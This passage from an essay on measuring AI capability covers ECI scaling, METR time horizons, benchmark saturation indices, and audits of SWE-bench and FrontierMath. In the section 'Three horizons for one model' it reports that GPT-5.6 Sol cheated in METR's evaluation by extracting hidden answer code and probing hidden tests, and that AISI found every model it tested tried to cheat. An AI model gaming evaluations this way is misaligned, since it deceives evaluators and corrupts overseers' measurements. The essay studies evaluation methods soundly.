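GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. But the totals depend on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to reward breadth. Three of the domains concern memory, so memory makes up 30% of the total. If those three counted as one domain, GPT-5 would score about 65%.

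The framework specifies tasks but has no fixed set of items. Anyone can assess a system by hand and add the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a system for the test, but two careful testers could get different totals.

An average lets a strength make up for a weakness. Suppose a system scores 100% in nine domains and 10% in long-term memory storage, while Paula scores 85% in all ten and Quentin scores 70% in all ten. A tester could rank them by the mean, by the lowest score, or by the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

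(100⁹ × 10)^(1/10) ≈ 79

| | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 91 | 79 | 10 |
| Paula | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Quentin | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| System's place | first | second | last |

The mean score is reasonable when someone else can make up for a system's weakness, as when an employee keeps notes for a system that forgets. The minimum score is better for work that needs every ability at once. For example, a system that retains nothing from one day to the next would lead a two-year project poorly, however well it reasons.

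The geometric mean is very sensitive to scores near zero. GPT-5's is 0% because it scored 0% for memory storage. If it had scored 1% there, its geometric mean would have been about 39%. Testers who use this formula therefore have to measure the weakest domain very precisely, and it's safer to publish all ten scores, as in the profile that Burnell and colleagues propose.

The choice between mean and minimum also separates two readings of the claim that AI outperforms every human. Comparing the system with a single person uses a mean across tasks. Comparing it with the best person at each task amounts to using a minimum, because the claim then holds only if the system's smallest lead is above zero.

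The scale is capped at the level of a well-educated adult, so even a total of 100% would leave open whether any expert is better than the system. GPT-5 already gets all 10 points in mathematics, and a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same score. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't measuring against the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people.

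A low score is more informative. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which was enough to refute any claim that it outperformed everyone at every task, though not the single-person claim. The cap excludes any lead a system has over the educated adult. Without it, a huge lead in mathematics and general knowledge might outweigh a low memory score.

The main objection to the method is that its ten domains come from studies of people. A psychologist can test a person's memory with a few short tasks because people who do well on one memory task tend to do well on others. This may not be true of machines. A model can repeat a long list of digits perfectly while the list is in its prompt, yet be unable to recall any of it in the next conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by testing many narrow abilities within each domain, but researchers would still have to check whether a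 model's scores on them predict its performance on other tasks of the same kind.

### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark can show a long-run trend, because benchmarks saturate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a test can distinguish between models only while they score in the middle of its range, and models now pass through the middle very quickly.

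Their solution is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses *item response theory*, a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together. Exam boards use the same theory to compare students who sat different papers. In the ECI, a whole benchmark plays the part of one item. If a model has ability C and a benchmark has difficulty D, the model's expected score is

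score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The number a sets how steep the curve is. On a steep benchmark, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score, so, as Epoch AI notes, it will probably saturate quickly.

The formula can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect them. Suppose an old model took only test A, a new model took only the harder test B, and a third model took both. For simplicity, let a = 1 on both tests.

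| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | – |
| Linking model | 88% | 12% |
| New model | – | 50% |

Rearranging the formula gives C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)), which is 0 for a score of 50%, about 2 for 88%, and about −2 for 12%. The old model's ability therefore equals the difficulty of test A, and the linking model's ability is 2 units higher. The difficulty of test B is 2 units above the linking model's ability, so it is 4 units above the difficulty of test A. The new model's ability equals the difficulty of test B, so it is 4 units above the old model's. Giving both models the same test would have been less useful, because the new model would get about 98% on test A and the old one about 2% on test B. In practice, the statistical fit also has to estimate each benchmark's steepness, which requires many more models and tests.

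An error in one link affects everything beyond it. Suppose the linking model had trained on some of test B's questions and scored 27% instead of 12%. Test B would then appear to be only 1 unit above the linking model, and the new model's lead over the old one would shrink from 4 units to 3, although neither model's score had changed.

Wrong answer keys also distort the scale. The curve in the formula rises to 100%, but a model that answers every question on Humanity's Last Exam correctly may score only around 85%. Unless the fit allows for this, it will place that model only about 1.7 units above the test's difficulty, even though the test can't set an upper limit on the model's ability.

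The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. In Epoch AI's table of models released up to August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, these four had the highest scores:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
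| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

The intervals overlap almost completely, so the table doesn't show which of the four is best. All four score well above GPT-5. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning improved by 6 points a year.

It is harder to say whether 14 points is a lot. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores may only rank systems, without showing how much better one is than another. Item response theory doesn't fully solve this, because the spacing of its scale depends on assuming that the curves are logistic. Replacing every ECI value C with 2^(C/10) and redrawing the curves to match would leave all the rankings and predicted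 scores unchanged. But models at 130, 140 and 150 would move to 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768, so steady progress would look exponential.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that show a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train models most easily because a computer can check the answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave a similar warning about the index it used in its assessment of Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

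The ECI's biggest limitation for comparisons with humans is that it doesn't rate people. Estimating their ratings from published human scores gives implausible results. OpenAI's PhD experts scored 69.7% on GPQA Diamond, between GPT-4's 39% and o1's 77.3%, which would put them somewhere between 126 and 143 on the index. On ARC-AGI-3, which was tested on members of the public in San Francisco, the median finisher counts as 100% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. That would put these people above 162, making them appear much more capable than the experts.

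The two answers conflict because the formula gives each test-taker only one number for ability. That works tolerably for language models, which tend to improve at many things together, but badly when people and models share a scale, because they find different things hard. In the example with tests A and B, a person might score 50% on A and 88% on B. Her score on A implies an ability of 0, and her score on B implies 6. The midpoint, 3, wrongly predicts 95% on A and 27% on B.

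To place humans on the scale, a tester would have to give the same people a wide range of the benchmarks the AI systems took, and report how well a single number fits their scores. The tester could then compare an AI with an individual person, but still wouldn't know which tasks the best specialists do better than the AI.

### METR's time horizon

The non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Most of its tasks are in software engineering. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

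METR first pays engineers to do the tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve. If a task takes people time t and the model's 50% horizon is H, the model's chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(H/t)))

At t = H the chance is 50%, and each halving of the task's length raises it by an amount that depends on β. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which P = 0.8, where β × log₂(H/t) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

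The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The longer time is 10.7 times the shorter, or about 3.4 doublings, so β is about 0.4. The curve then gives the model a 97% chance at a one-minute task and a 30% chance at a 20-hour task. It puts the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but the curve shouldn't be trusted that far from 50%. An employer who hears "nearly five hours" could easily expect the model to finish an afternoon's work without supervision, but it would fail half the time on tasks of that length.

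The scale has few tasks at its long end. Of the 170 tasks in the original March 2025 version, 66 took people under a minute and only a small number took eight hours or more. The horizon estimate is therefore very uncertain for a model that solves most of the long tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

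In January 2026 METR introduced a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated.

### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model sometimes cheated. According to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and submitted work designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

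| Runs with cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| counted as failures | 11.3 hours |
| left out | 71 hours |
| counted as successes | more than 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals a year and a half of progress. METR said it didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

Counting cheating as success is the hardest choice to defend in a comparison with people, unless the people were also allowed to cheat. Leaving out the runs where the model cheated will inflate the result if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve honestly. Counting those runs as failures probably understates the model's skill, because it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. But the resulting estimate, 11.3 hours, is still the best of the three for a claim that AI outperforms people, since any error is likely to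 count against the claim. The problem isn't limited to one model, as the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat.

### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents the next version of METR's scale. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original. METR estimated the human times for these longer tasks. This avoids paying people for weeks of work, but the scale now relies partly on estimates of how long people would take.

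The original chart showed horizons doubling every four months. In the update, some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were still weaker at tasks that require judgement than at programming.

In one judgement task, models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. METR also described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". A design could presumably meet the bar without being useful, or the two statements would conflict. In another task, models scored the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

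These results count against the claim that AI outperforms everyone at everything, since people are ahead at something that matters in research. But grading is again a problem with judgement tasks, because METR's staff decide what makes a test of AI useful and may prefer designs that resemble their own. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

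### Whether the human times are right

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the whole scale rests on poor human data. He reports that METR recruited 140 engineers for the main part of its original task set, mostly through its employees' professional contacts. They made 563 attempts, about four each. METR used 286 successful attempts for 97 tasks, or roughly three per task. Witkin argues that nobody can use three people from the same social network to estimate how long software engineers in general take.

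He also objects that METR paid by the hour, which rewards slow work, but this is only partly right because METR paid bonuses too. If an engineer on $100 an hour is the fastest at a task, finishing in three hours when others average four, she earns $900: $300 for her time, $200 for succeeding and $400 for being the fastest. If she takes six hours, she earns $800, including the bonus for succeeding. She therefore has a good reason to hurry if she expects to come first, but otherwise each extra hour earns her another $100.

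If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time doesn't change. Witkin's criticism therefore weakens claims such as "this model can do 12 hours of work" more than claims about the speed of progress. The trend would be wrong if the errors were larger for long tasks than for short ones, and three people per task are too few to rule that out.

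Contamination could also distort the trend. METR acknowledges that about a third of the tasks in that part of the original set had public solutions. Witkin checked 35 of METR's 46 task families and found that 21 had public solutions or tasks.

His other complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with other people or agents, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. METR had itself listed these differences from real work and rated the tasks for "messiness". No model then available succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. That figure is old, but it shows how much a horizon depends on which tasks testers include.

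METR has answered such criticism mainly by publishing notes on the method's limits, correcting a modelling error and changing the tasks. The open-ended tasks in the November update address the complaint about realism. But using estimated human times for the longest tasks makes Witkin's complaint about human data harder to answer.

### Horizons in real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the company's records of its own research to estimate how often coding agents completed less tidy research tasks without help.

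| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement since March may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) repeats this caution.

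In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's data are 41 times as long as his figure for Google and 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI.

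Part of that gap comes from how the two sides measure human time. METR's engineers were often new to the problem, and Naam reports an estimate that an expert in the exact field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's human times are for people who know the company's code, this alone could explain a factor of ten, leaving a factor of three or four. The rest could come from unclear instructions and connections to other work, both of which METR's original tasks mostly lacked.

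Naam also argues that the 80% horizon at OpenAI is growing much more slowly than forecasts predicted. The four percentages in the table above allow a rough check. If each range of task lengths is treated as a single typical length (2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are unreliable because the calculation extends the curve far below the shortest tasks in the table. But the results suggest that Naam and METR could both be right about the trend, because agents have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

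The possible tenfold advantage of specialists matters even more for a comparison with the best human. A task that METR rates at 12 hours might take the right expert little more than an hour, and a model with a 12-hour horizon would still fail at it half the time. METR's human times come only from people who succeeded, so the horizon can't be used to compare a model's success rate with a person's. A tester could fit the same curve to an individual engineer's attempts, including failures, and see whether the engineer's horizon is longer than the model's. Four attempts per engineer are far too few for this, and each engineer would have to try dozens of tasks, some lasting days.

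## Deciding when a test is used up

People tend to use "saturation" for three different ways a test can wear out. A system passes the human figure, the best systems reach the ceiling, or their scores become too close to rank them. These can happen years apart. GPT-3 beat the online workers' score on MMLU the day the test came out, but MMLU went on separating better models from worse ones for years. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro had solved one more problem than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which was not a statistically significant lead, so the test couldn't rank the two best models even though most of it was still unsolved.

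Whether it matters that a test is worn out depends on what the tester wants to learn from it. If five systems all score 90% and the best person scores 70%, the test can't rank the systems, but it still shows that each of them beats that person. By contrast, the teacher's timetable test could still rank weaker models, but no model could have shown a lead over the best adult, who was already at the ceiling.

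### How faulty items set the ceiling

Some tests, including MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, have items whose answer keys mark correct answers wrong. The ceiling on such a test, meaning the score for answering every item correctly, is 100% minus the share of those items. A score well above the ceiling suggests contamination or lucky guesses.

The better a system is, the larger the share of its failures that faulty items tend to explain. Suppose 25 of a test's 500 items are faulty. A weak system fails 250 items, including those 25, so faults explain 10% of its failures. A strong system fails only 40, including the same 25, so faults explain 62.5%. A tester can therefore find most of the faults by checking only the items that a strong system failed. But this check misses faults that raise the system's score by giving it credit for a wrong answer.

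### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation without reference to people, partly because good human baselines are rare. Under this definition, a benchmark is saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the benchmark's ceiling. If the models are indistinguishable but far from the ceiling, as on FrontierMath Tier 4 in October 2025, the benchmark has only *stagnated*, and a better kind of model could make it useful again.

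Their index uses the scores of the five best models. Let s₁ be the highest score, s₅ the fifth-highest, and m the number of items that the formula counts. The standard error of the gap between the two scores, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

Dividing the actual gap by this error gives R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and the index is

S = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.01 up to 0.3 low, values from 0.7 up to 0.9 high, and values of 0.9 or more very high.

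By default, m is the square root of the number of items. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and if m were the full number of items, the largest would hardly ever be classed as saturated. The choice of m matters a great deal. Suppose a test has 400 items, the best model scores 0.92 and the fifth scores 0.88.

| | Default, m = 20 | All items, m = 400 |
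|---|---|---|
| s₁(1 − s₁)/m | 0.00368 | 0.000184 |
| s₅(1 − s₅)/m | 0.00528 | 0.000264 |
| SE | 0.095 | 0.021 |
| R | 0.42 | 1.89 |
| Index | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Label | high | low |

The same test, with the same five models, can therefore count as highly saturated or barely saturated, depending on the setting. Akhtar and colleagues compared the two settings across their benchmarks and found that the benchmarks ranked in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label, but most of the others moved to a neighbouring one.

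Neither column gives a reliable label. The default treats a 400-item test as if it had 20 items, which exaggerates the noise. Counting all 400 items is standard statistics, but it makes the labels too lenient. If five systems were equally good, chance alone would put their highest and lowest scores about 1.6 standard errors apart on average, which gives an index of about 0.07 and the label "low". The index is useful for ranking benchmarks, but a maker shouldn't retire a test because of its label.

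The index also leaves out half of the definition, because Akhtar and colleagues take the highest score so far as the ceiling. As a result, it doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, has an index of 0.92, and its top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. LiveBench, whose makers update it regularly to avoid contamination, has an index of 0.99, though its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as stagnating.

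### What the 60 benchmarks show

The study covers 60 text benchmarks, most of which appeared in at least five of the reports that large AI developers published between 2022 and late 2025. On the default setting, 29 have a high index or above, including 14 rated very high. Some of the 29 have only stagnated, so saying that nearly half are saturated overstates the result.

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. That difference is small and not statistically significant by itself, but age remained a predictor in a regression that included the other properties. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually adapt their models to any fixed benchmark, but note that their data can't establish the cause.

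The finding about size is partly circular, because the formula for the index includes the number of items. With the same two scores, 0.92 and 0.88, the default index is 0.84 for 400 items, 0.64 for 2,500 and 0.41 for 10,000. The formula includes size because larger tests separate models better, but this means a regression of the index on size will find a relationship whether or not larger tests resist saturation better in practice. To find out whether size helps, a designer could draw random subsets of different sizes from one large benchmark and count how often subsets of each size rank the models correctly.

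Private test sets showed no benefit, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that makers shouldn't rely on secrecy alone. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If privacy halved the chance of saturation, from 48% to 24%, at least two of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit. The index also doesn't measure whether scores are inflated, which privacy helps prevent even if scores bunch together just as fast.

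Benchmarks with open-ended answers resisted saturation no better than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks seemed less saturated than others of the same age. One example was ARC-AGI, whose first version has since saturated, so a study like this goes out of date quickly.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

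SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix bugs reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model succeeds if its fix passes tests that it isn't shown. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers then used this subset as a standard measure of programming ability.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, raising the question of whether the models or the problems were at fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. One problem requires a change to a diagram tool, and its tests fail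 any solution that doesn't contain a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems, which OpenAI chose because o3 struggled with them. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. If none of those 82 can be solved from the description, the ceiling is about 83.6%, and the record of 80.9% was already close to it.

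GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests require a setting that the description doesn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later release of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

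Faulty tests had therefore pushed scores down while contamination pushed them up, and nobody could work out the true score from the published one. OpenAI decided on its own to stop reporting its scores. It had helped to build the test, which makes its criticism in the audit more believable, but it also sells programming models that compete on such tests, so it has an interest in which test everyone uses. Epoch AI chose the milder remedy of keeping the results on its site, in *SWE-bench Verified*, under the label "Flawed".

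OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but withdrew the recommendation five months later. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and AI agents supervised by researchers confirmed 200 of them. A separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

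Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, but correct solutions can still pass these. Excluding them, about 23% of tasks could reject correct work by the agents' count, and about 25% by the engineers' count. That should limit scores to around 75 to 77%, yet the best model scored 80.3%. Models must have passed some tasks whose tests required more than the instructions said. They could have guessed the missing requirement from nearby code or remembered the fix. In February, OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though much less than in Verified.

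OpenAI again had an interest in the outcome. It published its reasons but did not say in either announcement how many broken tasks would have been acceptable. Without a set limit, a developer could keep a faulty test while its models were winning and drop the test once they fell behind. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but a limit set in advance would have ruled it out.

### FrontierMath

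FrontierMath has a base set of problems, Tiers 1 to 3, and a research-level Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in July 2025. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled all its runs of different models and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. More runs added very little. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had. Epoch AI concluded that less than 70% of the problems were within reach of the models available at the time.

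Seven months later, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right. If a third of a test's answers are wrong, even a model that solves every problem correctly will score only about 67%, so errors in the test may largely explain what had looked like a limit of the models.

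Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

In total, 42% of the problems had needed a correction or had to go, in a benchmark that expert mathematicians had written and vetted.

Scores were much higher on the corrected version of FrontierMath. Before the correction, GPT-5.4 Pro had set a record with 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% and 88% in June. Fable 5 is a newer model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the corrections. Measuring that would require scoring the same model on both versions.

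Even single errors mattered on such a small test. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a mistake in its grading of one Tier 4 problem, according to the log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. GPT-5 Pro was among the models that had solved the problem without getting credit. Three months earlier, it had set a record by a margin of one problem.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (early September 2026), claims that the model "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4 with a score of 98%. Two of the 43 problems are public and normally don't count, so this score means Astra missed one of 41. On 12 September, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位, reported that Astra had now solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 had been in use for about 14 months.

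Epoch AI based this decision on what AI systems had solved, so we can't infer from it how any person would have done. Tier 4 had not been good at ranking the leading AI systems before then, either. Astra's ten-point lead over Fable 5 amounts to four problems, or about 1.7 standard errors.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to much of it, so outsiders have a reason to doubt a record set by an OpenAI model. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* says that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions at that time. But GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on those (25%) than on the ones Epoch AI had held back (55%), though Epoch AI did not consider the difference statistically significant. Astra's score is even harder to explain by access. Unless OpenAI has received more problems since, at least 13 of the 41 were new to the company, and Astra missed at most one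 of them.

Epoch AI had a new test to promote when it retired Tier 4, which may have made it quicker to retire the old one. It had announced the successor, FrontierMath Erdős (2026), which is made up of open problems, less than two weeks earlier. In May it had already published an essay called "RIP classic reasoning benchmarks", listed among the posts on Epoch AI's *AI in math*. But every problem had been solved, so it's hard to argue that Epoch AI acted too soon. It also published how many of its problems were wrong, which didn't help its reputation.

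### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, combines several benchmarks into one Intelligence Index and replaces them when they are used up. Version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, three tests that AI companies often cite in their marketing, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Although no model had become worse, the highest score on the index fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*.

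In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, "due to saturation", because it no longer separated the leading models well enough. The same update replaced two tests of AI agents with harder ones, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Bench Banking. The company had retired both replacements by version 5.0.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists 14 tests as "legacy evaluations":

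- science and mathematics: GPQA Diamond, SciCode, CritPt, MATH-500 and AIME 2025
- general knowledge and reasoning: Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro and AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents
- programming and agents: LiveCodeBench, FrontierCode 1.1, Terminal-Bench Hard, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ²-Bench Telecom and τ³-Banking

Several of these remain in the index as harder selections of questions or as later versions. The index now uses 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, under the name HLE-Diamond, and a "hard subset" of 40 problems from the second version of CritPt. Of the nine tests in the June index, only AA-Omniscience, the company's own test of knowledge and made-up answers, is still included in much the same form.

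Artificial Analysis makes these decisions itself. It cites as evidence that a test no longer separates the leading models, but its June announcement gives no threshold. The company also has a commercial reason to keep the scores spread out, since a ranking full of ties is useful to few people. Dropping tests that no longer separate the leading models is sensible for a ranking, but it makes the index unsuitable for tracking progress towards a fixed human standard. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) also switched to new AI models for grading, and scores rose slightly.

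### A rule to publish at launch

In all these cases, someone with a stake in the result saw the scores before deciding whether the test was used up. A test maker could avoid this by publishing a retirement rule with the test. The thresholds below are judgement calls, but they have to be fixed before any system takes the test.

1. Before launch, outside experts check at least 200 random items, or all of them if there are fewer. The maker publishes the estimated ceiling and its margin of error.
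2. Whenever a system sets a record, reviewers check every item it failed and an equal number that it passed. Careful review at the start isn't enough, since SWE-bench Verified had three engineers check each problem and still contained at least 82 bad ones.
3. If more than 10% of the items turn out to be faulty, or a system can recite private answers, the maker withdraws the scores. Once there is a corrected version, the maker scores the same systems on both.
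4. Every six months, the maker compares the best and fifth-best systems item by item. If they are less than 2.7 standard errors apart, the test no longer ranks the leaders. (Five equally good systems would be further apart than that only about one time in twenty.)
5. A test that no longer ranks the leaders retires if the best score is within three points of the ceiling. If the best score is lower, the test has only stagnated, and the maker adds items.
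6. Once the best person tested comes within three points of the ceiling, nobody may use the test to claim that a system is better than the best people, even if it still ranks systems well.
7. A panel without members from the maker, the funders or the developers of the systems applies the rule. The maker gives it every system's result on every item.
8. A retired test runs alongside its replacement for six months, so that scores on the two can be linked.

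The item-by-item results in step 4 can change whether a test stays in use, even when the published scores are the same. In the example with 400 items, the best system scores 92% and the fifth scores 88%, a gap of 16 items. If they disagree on 72 items, with the best system right on 44 and the fifth on 28, the gap is 16/√72, or 1.9 standard errors, and the test no longer ranks the leaders. If they disagree on only 30 items, with the best system right on 23 and the fifth on 7, the gap is 16/√30, or 2.9 standard errors, and the test stays in use.

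## Tests without a fixed ceiling

A test with an answer key can't measure knowledge beyond that of the people who wrote the key. Even if the best expert in a field writes it, a system that knows more than she does can at most get full marks. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, as systems approach that limit, people can no longer write hard enough questions, check a proposed answer key or judge a long solution as a whole. They also can't tell whether a question is hard or just badly posed.

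Most ways around this use tasks that are easier to check than to do. Anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but finding those two factors takes longer. With such tasks, the tester doesn't need to know the answer in advance.

### Renewing the questions

The simplest remedy is to keep writing new questions. On Dynabench, Kiela and colleagues' platform, people write questions that fool a model, and a stronger model replaces it in the next round. LiveBench bases its new questions on recent competitions, papers and news.

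New questions reduce contamination and can delay saturation, but people still have to know the answers, so the ceiling remains. Changing the questions also makes scores harder to compare over time. A system that scores 60% in January and 60% on harder questions in June has improved, but testers can only tell by running the January version on the June questions. People would also have to retake the test after every update to keep the human baseline current.

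### Problems nobody has solved

An unsolved problem in mathematics has no answer key. If the solver writes a proof in the programming language Lean, a computer can check it, even if no person could have found it.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses this method to build a benchmark from questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these questions, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026. He picked those whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a leading journal. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean.

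One of the problems, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} is an example, because its 16 selections give each sum from 0 to 15 exactly once. Erdős conjectured that in such a set of n numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

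That solution cost more than the benchmark allows, so it didn't count towards Astra's official score. In the official test, each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts it solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

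| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
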